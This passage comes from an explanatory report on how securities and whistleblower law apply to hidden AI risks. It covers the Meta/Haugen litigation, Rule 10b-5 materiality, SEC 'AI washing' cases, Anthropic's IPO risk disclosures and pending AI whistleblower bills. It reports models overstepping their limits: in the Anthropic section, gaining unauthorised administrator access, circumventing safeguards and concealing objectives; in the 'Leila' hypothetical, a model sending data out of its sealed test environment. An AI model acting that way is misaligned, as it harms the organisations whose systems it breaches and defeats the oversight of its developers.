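The SEC has not publicly charged Meta over any of Haugen's complaints or said that it investigated them. The Harvard paper criticised the agency's "inaction" in 2023, but, as with OpenAI, the SEC may have investigated them without saying so, since it sometimes closes investigations without disclosing them. Bloomberg Law's *Roblox Case at SEC Concluded in May, Agency Document Shows* (2025) describes a seven-month SEC case involving the video-game platform Roblox. The case became public only because the head of an investment data firm requested the agency's records, and the document he received didn't explain what the case was about.

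The five-year limit for seeking a penalty has probably passed, since Zuckerberg testified in March 2021. Even the latest statements that shareholders have challenged date from October 2021, so the SEC would need an agreement with Meta to extend the deadline.

A fine might not have changed much. Facebook made a profit of $10.4 billion in the second quarter of 2021 alone, according to Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021). In 2019, the company had paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had misused Facebook users' data.

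Haugen can't receive an award without an SEC case. The agency can base an award on money that other authorities collect only if it has first won a qualifying case of its own, so the states' $17.1 billion doesn't make her eligible.

### What the shareholders' judge accepted and rejected

In November 2021 the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann sued Meta and several executives on behalf of shareholders, according to the firm's *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Ohio's public pension fund and a Danish one lead the case. Their complaint drew largely on Haugen's information, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. Investors said they lost money when Facebook's shares fell on four days in September and October 2021, after the revelations began (*Meta Hit with Class Action Over Facebook Stock Price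 Drops*).

Meta asked Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (30 September 2024) covered 60 statements on four subjects. A judge at this stage assumes that the investors' factual claims are true, so she decided which claims would amount to fraud if the investors could prove them, not whether Meta had lied.

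| Subject | Main internal evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal enforcement of the rules | XCheck, a programme that spared many prominent users from the normal rules | Claims over two statements survived |
| Algorithms and moderation | Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech | Dismissed |
| Instagram and young users | Research on body image, suicide and self-injury | Most claims survived |
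| User growth | Existing users opened 32% to 56% of sampled new accounts | Dismissed |

The judge treated Mosseri's remark about small effects as a statement of fact because he was describing research findings and hadn't presented it as his opinion. Given the amount of internal research on harm, she held that investors had sufficiently alleged the remark was misleading. She took the same view of Meta's claim that teenage girls had told researchers Instagram helped their mental health, which is close to what Instagram told CBS. She also refused to excuse statements just because executives had made them in interviews or on social media. According to a law firm's summary at Mondaq, she also found the allegations about the company's intent and the investors' losses strong enough to proceed.

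The dismissed claims are more useful to someone preparing a complaint. The investors cited an internal analysis of hate speech but didn't say who wrote it, when, or what data it covered, so the judge gave it no weight. The investors also challenged Mosseri's statement that there was little research on whether social media was good for children under 13. The judge found this wasn't misleading, because they could point only to research on teenagers. In both instances, Haugen's documents raised reasonable suspicions but didn't contradict the statement at issue.

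Her treatment of the duplicate accounts is less persuasive. She called 5,000 sign-ups a small sample and said the investors hadn't shown that it represented all new accounts. A random sample of 5,000 is large enough to estimate a percentage with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The better objection is that nobody had explained how Facebook chose the accounts. If they all came from one country where duplicates are common, even a million would be little evidence about the rest of the world. The ruling concerned what Facebook told investors about its users, so it didn't decide whether Facebook had overcharged advertisers.

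### The states' settlement and Congress

State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after the *Journal* began its series. They later sued under consumer protection law, which doesn't require anyone to have bought shares. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) accused Meta of concealing internal findings about severe harm to young people. The State of Tennessee also alleged that Meta had restricted employees' access to alarming results, and that Zuckerberg and other leaders had repeatedly refused to fund measures to reduce the harm.

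On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The agreement ended a trial over whether the company had designed addictive products for children (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta also promised daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, a default nighttime block and new controls for parents. It presents these changes as a continuation of its earlier work and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them (Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026).

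It is hard to say how much of this Haugen caused. The timing suggests that her disclosures helped start the investigation, and at least one private lawsuit over harm to teenage girls also recounts the leak. But attorneys general can demand documents directly from a company, so they didn't have to rely on hers, and they sued over the design of the apps as well as what Meta had said about them. One argument in her complaint about teenagers warned investors that government action could become expensive. The settlement supports that argument, since its maximum payment is 171 times what Facebook paid the SEC over Cambridge Analytica.

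Congress has done less. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had led the hearings on Haugen's disclosures, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

In September 2025 senators held another hearing, on allegations that Meta had suppressed research on child safety. Jason Sattizahn, who had worked at the company for more than six years, was among the whistleblowers who said Meta had erased data on the grooming of children in virtual reality. In his written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he called Meta's public response to these allegations "dishonest, at best". If the whistleblowers are right, Meta was still hiding unfavourable research years after Haugen left.

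### Facebook's surveys and AI evaluations

AI companies also know things about their products that outsiders can't easily check. Before releasing a model, a company may run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Testers might ask for help with a cyberattack in a thousand different ways and count how often the model complies. If the company then tells investors that the model is secure, an employee can compare that claim with the results, as Haugen's lawyers did with Instagram.

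Evaluations avoid some of the problems with Facebook's surveys. A company can give the same model the same requests again, and it doesn't have to ask unhappy teenagers what is causing their unhappiness. Ruth has especially good evidence because she knows that the model failed the same test her company told investors it had passed, which is a more direct contradiction than Haugen usually had.

But a failed evaluation usually shows only that harm is possible, whereas the girls in Facebook's surveys described harm they believed had already happened. An AI company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it tested an early version, that it switched off the safeguards for the test, or that monitoring would catch an attacker in real use. Ruth's report would therefore be much stronger if it recorded the model version, the date, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the score needed to pass.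 The judge in the Meta case rejected evidence that lacked this kind of detail.

Facebook boasted that it found over 90% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, while its internal estimates put the share of all hate speech it removed as low as 3% to 5%. Both figures can be true, since Facebook might remove only 40 of 1,000 hateful posts but find 37 of those 40 itself. An AI company could similarly announce that its safeguards block 99% of known attacks while its own testers get past them half the time with new attacks. An insider who wants to show that the announcement is misleading has to explain what each percentage measures.

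Haugen's case also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Mosseri's remark about children under 13 caused Meta no trouble in the shareholders' case because the investors couldn't point to any research on children that young. A company that studies a danger carefully creates documents that an employee can send to the SEC, and one that publishes detailed results gives investors more statements to challenge. If Ruth's employer had never run the security test, the model would have been just as easy to attack, but she would have had no failed result to report.

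## When does hiding an AI risk break securities law?

A company can often stay silent about a danger without committing securities fraud, but it can't lie about the danger to people who buy or sell its shares, or mislead them by sharing only the reassuring facts. Most fraud cases are brought under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, which courts interpret in ways that make some AI secrets much riskier to keep than others.

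### What the SEC and investors have to prove

Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove that someone made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. It must also prove scienter, an intent to deceive, which courts generally interpret to include serious recklessness about the truth. A private investor who sues must prove these elements and several others.

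| Element | SEC | Private investor |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | Yes | Yes |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness | Yes | Yes |
| Connection with a sale of securities | Yes | Yes, and the investor must have bought or sold |
| Reliance on the statement | No | Yes |
| Financial loss caused by the statement | No | Yes |

Suppose a pension fund paid $20 million for shares in the funding round where Ruth's employer claimed that its model had passed the security test. If the shares have since doubled in value, the fund has no losses to recover as damages, but the SEC could still sue over the lie.

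Reliance is easier to prove when the company is listed. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court approved a presumption that people who trade on a public market rely on the company's public statements, because the share price reflects them. A private company's shares have no such price, so the pension fund would normally have to show that it had heard or read the claim about the test.

Private investors also have to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand the company's documents. An insider's evidence can get them past that stage, as Haugen's did for some of the claims against Meta.

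Intent is often the hardest element to prove. The chief executive who told investors that the model had passed might have read only a manager's favorable summary. The most useful evidence Ruth could give the SEC might therefore be an email showing that he received the real result before he spoke.

When the SEC can't prove intent, it can still use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act to penalize some misstatements that a company makes carelessly while offering or selling securities. Under Section 11 of the same act, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake. An AI company's safety claims therefore carry more legal risk in its registration statement than almost anywhere else.

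### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in shipping fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

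In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), an investor sued under Rule 10b-5, alleging a violation of Item 303, a separate SEC requirement that companies report known trends reasonably likely to affect their results. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that violating Item 303 isn't enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must also identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

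The Court called complete silence a "pure omission" and contrasted it with a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but leaves out something critical. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

Companies can still be liable for silence in other ways. The SEC can enforce Item 303 itself, and Section 11 imposes liability for registration statements that leave out required facts. But these duties fall mainly on companies that are listed or about to list. A private AI company doesn't publish the reports that Item 303 covers, so it faces much less legal risk for staying silent.

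AI companies talk about safety often, which gives them many chances to tell half-truths. The statement "We test every model for security before release" would be accurate at Ruth's company, but an investor would probably assume that the models pass. Saying "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" carries less legal risk, because courts usually treat vague boasts as statements no sensible investor relies on.

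### How big a risk has to be

Basic, a company that made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued because they had missed the higher price. But the talks might have failed, so it wasn't obvious that they mattered.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so a remote event can be material if it would be large enough. Jurors in western states receive a version of the general standard through the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities misrepresentations or omissions materiality*. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Jurors must apply this test to the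 circumstances at the time, without hindsight.

Suppose investors value Ruth's company at $100 billion, and the flaw that the security test exposed creates a 2% chance of a model theft that would destroy 60% of that value. The expected loss is $1.2 billion, or 1.2% of the company's value. Most investors would want to know about that risk before agreeing on a price.

A 60% chance of losing 2% has the same expected loss, but many investors would worry about it less because they could easily survive the worst outcome. What investors already know also matters. If everyone had already assumed a 2% chance of theft, the failed test would add nothing to the total mix. If the test raised the chance from 2% to 5%, the expected loss would rise from $1.2 billion to $3 billion, and the $1.8 billion increase is a better measure of what the company hid.

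Courts don't set a numerical cutoff for materiality, such as an expected loss of 1%. Nobody can measure the odds of an unprecedented theft that precisely, and a fixed threshold would give a company an incentive to estimate its risks just below the threshold. In *Basic*, the Court refused to say that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. According to the study guide Casebriefs, no single event or factor short of closing the deal is necessary or sufficient to make the talks material.

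The Court took the same approach in 2011 in a case about Zicam, a cold remedy that some doctors had linked to loss of smell. The manufacturer argued that reports of the problem could not be material unless they were statistically significant, and all nine justices disagreed. An AI company would have similar trouble arguing that a dangerous result was immaterial merely because its testers had seen it only a few times.

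This flexibility makes the law hard to follow. In *Materiality in Review*, the lawyer Terrell (2021) says that complying with securities law and judging compliance in hindsight both require a crystal ball. After a theft, a 2% risk will look much larger than it did when executives decided not to mention it, whatever the jury instruction requires.

Human extinction fits the test badly because knowing the odds doesn't help an investor choose between stocks. If she sold her AI shares and bought shares in a supermarket chain, she still would not escape. This is true even though a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 10%, which would be enormous by ordinary standards. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes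 Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, as "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures. His example is the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

An insider's complaint to the SEC may therefore be stronger if it concerns weak security than if it concerns a global catastrophe. She can strengthen a complaint about catastrophe by explaining how the risk could hurt the company first. A model that looked likely to escape its developer's control would alarm customers and regulators long before it caused any deaths, and either group could reduce the company's revenue.

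### Calling a past event a possibility

In 2015 Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data improperly. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned investors only that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation. The full scandal broke in March 2018 and Facebook's shares fell. Shareholders sued, arguing that Facebook had presented improper access as a mere possibility when the company knew it had already happened.

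A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of it by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, even if nobody yet knows how much damage will follow. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warning as a prediction about harm to Facebook's business, not a claim that improper access had never occurred.

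Bumatay's reading is grammatically possible, but investors read a warning to learn about the company's present position. A tenant whose landlord warns that a burst pipe could ruin the furniture will assume the flat isn't already flooded. The majority's rule is hard to apply, though, because a large company constantly has small security failures and can't list them all. It has to decide which ones are material, and the answer can be uncertain.

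Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 6 November 2024 and dismissed the appeal 16 days later without deciding the legal question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Other courts can disagree, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Michigan, had earlier treated warnings of this kind as statements only about the future.

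The SEC had already used the same theory against Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had presented the misuse of data as hypothetical for more than two years after learning of a real case. An AI company runs the same risk if it writes "our safeguards could fail" when its staff know that they already have. A dated incident report might be all an insider needs to prove that the failure came before the statement.

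### Three ways to handle a failed test

Ruth's employer could have handled the failed security test in several ways, and securities law treats them very differently.

In the example so far, the company tells investors in a funding round that the model passed the test. The statement is false, the company makes it while selling shares, and Ruth can show who received the results. The company's best defence is probably that the statement wasn't material. It could argue that investors were paying for the model's abilities and never asked about the test. That would be hard to believe if, for example, a hospital group that supplies 30% of the company's revenue buys only models that have passed. With evidence like that, Ruth has a strong claim to report.

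Now suppose the company says nothing about the test. It is private and has no duty to file regular reports, so after *Macquarie* its silence alone isn't fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). Ruth would have to find a statement that the silence made misleading. It might be in the presentation to investors, in an answer to a buyer's questions, or in the information the company must give employees when it grants them a large amount of equity. If none of these mentions security, she has little to report.

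Staying silent is riskier for anyone who trades the company's shares. An executive who knows about the failure and sells his shares to a buyer who doesn't may be guilty of insider trading, which Rule 10b-5 also covers. Ruth could face the same accusation if she sells vested shares in a tender offer while she knows that the model failed.

In a third version, the company tells every investor that the model failed, that criminals could use it to break into hospitals, and that it will release the model anyway. Some investors leave and the rest buy, but none of them has been deceived, so the SEC has almost nothing to enforce. It can require a company to describe its risks properly before a public offering, but it can't block the offering just because the product is dangerous. Every US prospectus has to state this limit in some form. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*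 (2026), filed two days before the company listed, carries a standard notice on its cover that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the document is accurate.

The third company may be the most dangerous because it knowingly releases an unsafe model. Disclosure lets investors refuse the risk or demand a lower price for taking it, but the hospitals' patients can do neither.

### What the SEC has charged

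The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI, which its officials call "AI washing". The table lists seven of them. The claims in the three lawsuits are allegations.

| Year | Company or person | False claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
| 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 penalty |
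| 2024 | Ilit Raz, founder of the AI hiring startup Joonko | Invented customers and revenue; raised at least $21 million | SEC lawsuit |
| 2024 | Rimar Capital and two executives | AI ran its trading platform; raised nearly $4 million | $310,000 in penalties |
| 2025 | Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | No penalty |
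| 2025 | Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate | AI completed customers' purchases; raised over $42 million | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges |
| 2026 | Two shell entities behind a crypto platform | AI produced their trading signals; took $12.5 million | SEC lawsuit |

Saniger told investors that Nate's software could buy goods from any online shop without human help. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand. Nasdaq-listed Presto made a similar claim about its voice product, although most orders needed human intervention. The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

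The latest of these cases has little to do with AI developers. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a platform whose AI trading signals never existed. Its operators allegedly posed in WhatsApp groups as advisers at well-known financial firms and drew in more than 300 investors.

In all of these cases, the accused exaggerated what their technology or business could do, and none concerned whether a model was dangerous. The same law applies to misstatements about safety, but an insider who reported one would be asking the SEC to do something new. Deciding whether a company misdescribed a security test requires more technical judgement than counting how many drive-through orders a person took, and the SEC has less experience of it.

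The SEC may be getting more interested in AI disclosures. David Woodcock, its head of enforcement, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). SEC staff have issued guidance on the subject and an advisory committee has proposed disclosures, but neither is a binding rule. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's staff are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, though hiding a safety failure doesn't quite fit either category.

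Woodcock's wider priorities are more encouraging. WilmerHale says they include fraud and abuses of investor trust, with particular attention to retail investors (ordinary members of the public). Few of them could buy shares in the leading AI developers while those companies were private. That changed when SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

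### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 is an unusually full example of a company disclosing a danger and proceeding. Its risk factors, the section listing what could go wrong, fill 93 of its 335 pages, while SpaceX used 38 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

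Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It warned that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own, that its models could progress faster than its safety measures, and that its strongest models could already give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

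Several of these passages describe events that have already happened. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Facebook's 2016 report lacked this kind of wording. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills recounts one incident in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

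Anthropic updated the warnings a week later, in an amendment dated 2 November. It told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research progress, which is set in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". His criticism is fair for the key sentence, in which Anthropic reports concerns from inside and outside the company but does not estimate the odds. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

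An investor would still struggle to call that sentence a half-truth. Amodei's estimate is public, so it is part of the total mix of information, and the warning is alarming enough without it. An insider would have a better case if she knew something that neither the filing nor the news contained. For instance, Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their behaviour. Nothing public suggests that this was misleading. But if any company published a sentence like that after its staff had recorded such a decline, the Cambridge Analytica ruling would apply.

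Anthropic's legal form may make safety more important to its investors than to investors in other companies. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A company that sells shares on this basis would find it awkward to argue later that a false statement about safety didn't matter to the buyers.

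### Does every public harm become investor fraud?

Almost any disaster lowers a company's share price, and the company has almost always said something reassuring beforehand. Lawyers can therefore turn an oil spill, a data leak or a chatbot's bad advice into a claim that the company lied to shareholders. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine mocks this tendency with the slogan "everything is securities fraud". Critics see it as a way to regulate products through the SEC, which Congress never asked to regulate them.

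They also object that the money goes to the wrong people. If criminals used Ruth's model to shut down a hospital, a fund that had bought the company's shares might recover some of its losses in a securities case. The patients would get nothing from that case, and the company's current shareholders would bear the cost.

The usual reply is that harm alone proves none of the elements of fraud. Someone must have made a false or misleading statement, and under Rule 10b-5 they must have known it was false or been reckless about it. *Macquarie* strengthened this reply by protecting companies that stay silent. A company that warns its investors honestly is also protected, however much damage it does. The Meta case supports the reply too, because the judge dismissed most of the challenged statements about content moderation and user growth even though the documents behind them were embarrassing.

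That answers the claim about *every* harm, though less completely for AI than for most industries, because a company that publishes safety policies, test results and interviews with its chief executive will have said something relevant to almost any accident. The objection about who gets the money is harder to answer. Fraud cases may deter lying, but penalties and damages depend on what happened to investors, and shareholders can lose little even when everyone else suffers terrible harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public, which no securities law requires.

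### Developers that securities law can't reach

All of this assumes the developer has investors the SEC protects. The law's coverage varies widely among the organisations that might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

A listed company that mainly develops AI, such as Anthropic, is the most exposed because it publishes regular reports and a serious failure would affect its whole value. A private company such as OpenAI has to avoid lies and half-truths but can leave more undisclosed. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with a huge advertising business, so materiality is harder to prove. A flaw that would cost $2 billion is 2% of the value of a $100 billion company but only 0.05% of the value of a $4 trillion one. A DeepMind insider would have to show that the danger threatened Alphabet as a whole or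 was important to its investors for another reason.

Some AI developers sell no securities within reach of US law. A foreign laboratory might be funded by its founder or by investors in its own country. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was funded by its founder's hedge fund. Private investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 only over securities that trade on a US exchange or change hands in the United States. The SEC can also pursue a foreign sale if significant parts of the fraud took place in the United States or had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, is within reach because its shares trade in New York. A developer's source of money matters more than its nationality, so an American nonprofit funded entirely by donations would also fall outside the rule, although lying to donors may break other laws.

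If the US government ran an AGI laboratory itself, the laboratory would have no shareholders to deceive. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers such a project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, without predicting or recommending it. The laboratory's technical staff would still be the first to see a dangerous result, but they could not report its concealment as securities fraud, and they might commit a crime by sending classified test results to the SEC.

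Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a project of this kind have its own protected channel for dissent, where a surrogate argues the objector's case so the objector can stay anonymous. She suggests placing the channel under the law that protects federal whistleblowers. Another option is to relax the existing test, which requires a contractor's employee to report a "substantial and specific danger" to be protected. Under the relaxed test, the employee would only need to reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

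Nolan identifies nationalisation as one of the political risks in Anthropic's filing. The government could also take control without buying out shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets it compel private companies to accept national defence contracts. A company working under such contracts would still have shareholders, and Rule 10b-5 would still forbid it to lie to them, but secrecy rules might let it tell them very little.

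## What have lawmakers and AI companies added for dangers that break no securities law?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a whistleblower law for AI, though there were bills and drafts that would protect people who report dangers that break no law. A narrower California law has been in force since January 2026, and the European Union began protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act in August. AI companies have promised not to silence staff who raise safety concerns, but employees would struggle to enforce most of those promises in court.

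### A lawful model that might escape

Leila, a colleague of Ruth's, maintains the computers their company uses to test new models. She notices that one model keeps finding ways to send data out of its sealed test environment, and she thinks it could escape and break into other companies' systems. Her manager says the launch schedule leaves no time to fix this. The company has told investors nothing about the test environment, and as far as Leila knows, it has broken no law. She writes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, and the company fires her.

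| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect Leila? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 21F and Section 806 | In force | No, because she reported no fraud or securities violation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senate bill | Probably, if CAISI counts as a regulatory agency |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | Unclear, because its danger standard comes from a law for federal employees |
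| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if managing serious risks is part of her job and she feared a catastrophe |
| EU whistleblower rules | In force | No, because she wrote to an American agency |

Two older laws might help Leila. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as an exception. Its labour law covers an employee who reports a practice she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A federal law gives similar protection to employees of government contractors, and several AI developers sell to the government. But that law covers only reports made to listed recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract, and CAISI may not be one of them.

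### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Chuck Grassley leads the group, and his office cites his 2024 letter to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements as background. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, publicly traded or private. It would therefore cover a self-employed tester, who may have no claim under either securities statute.

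The bill would protect insiders who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It would also protect those who report a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill, because whistleblowers don't have to identify a law that their employer broke.

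Judges have already applied the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law for federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered the dismissal of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Leila's warning should do well on this test, since she can point to a particular model, records of what it did and a launch date. A warning only that advanced AI might one day escape human control would do much worse, even though that harm would be far greater.

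The words "failure to appropriately respond" could leave some whistleblowers unprotected. A company that has begun looking into a danger can say that it is responding, and a court would have to judge whether the response was good enough. Leila's manager refused to fix the problem, which helps her. If she had written to the government an hour after noticing the problem, she might not have been reporting a failure to respond.

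Her choice of agency is a bigger problem. The bill protects reports to the attorney general, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to act. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. The bill may therefore not protect Leila for writing to CAISI, even though its officials are the ones best able to understand her letter. A court might read the list broadly enough to include CAISI, but she would be safer sending a copy to a senator.

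The list also omits journalists and outside safety groups, so the bill would not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with such a group.

The bill's remedies combine parts of the two securities statutes. Leila would complain to the Labor Department first and could take her case to a federal jury if the department was slow to decide, as under Section 806. She could win her job back with double back pay, as under Section 21F. The bill takes its rules on proof from the airline whistleblower law, which uses the same two-step test as Section 806.

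One drawback of borrowing from the airline law is that an employee has only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, half of what Section 806 allows, and she can't sue without doing that first. The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learned the important facts, so an engineer who read only the bill could easily miss the 90-day deadline.

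Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force Leila into arbitration before she sought relief. But the bill doesn't forbid a company from asking her to sign such a waiver. The company would pay no penalty under the bill for using one, whereas it could for a waiver that violated Rule 21F-17. Although the waiver would be void, an employee who thought it was valid would stay silent.

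The bill offers no awards. The SEC funds its awards from penalties, and a company that has broken no law pays no penalties. Congress could create a separate fund, or offer awards only for reports of violations. As the bill stands, someone with $2 million of equity at risk could at best recover what she lost.

AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, supports the bill but wants it strengthened. The group compared the bill with best practice and notes that it protects only employees and independent contractors. An unpaid adviser who saw the same test records as Leila would have no claim under the bill.

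### A Senate amendment and a House draft

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it has to pass. They also say the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

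The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which keeps it on file until a senator calls it up and does not reject it. Senators submitted more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that day, and most amendments submitted this way never get a vote.

The House proposal is part of a much larger, 269-page draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it for public comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). A year earlier, MeriTalk reported that Obernolte and another congressman would lead the House version of Grassley's bill.

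The whistleblower section of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of S. 1792, including its rules on who can receive reports, its remedies and its ban on forced arbitration. But it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, and it drops the separate protection for reporting security lapses. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. One of these paragraphs covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the section still protects reports of those dangers, but unlike S. 1792, it does not mention national security.

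The cross-reference may not protect Leila. Her employer would argue that the older law protects disclosures by federal employees and job applicants, so nothing a private engineer says can qualify. She could reply that this reading would give the cross-reference almost no effect in a section about AI employers. Her reading makes more sense, but she would have to win a dispute that the wording of S. 1792 avoids.

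The draft would help her in other ways. CAISI's director would write rules and license the independent auditors who examine large AI developers, so CAISI would look much more like a regulatory agency. The audits would cover how well those developers control catastrophic risks, and a company that obstructed an audit would break federal law. An employee could report the obstruction without relying on the danger standard. The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the whistleblower section has no expiry date.

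For the same three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

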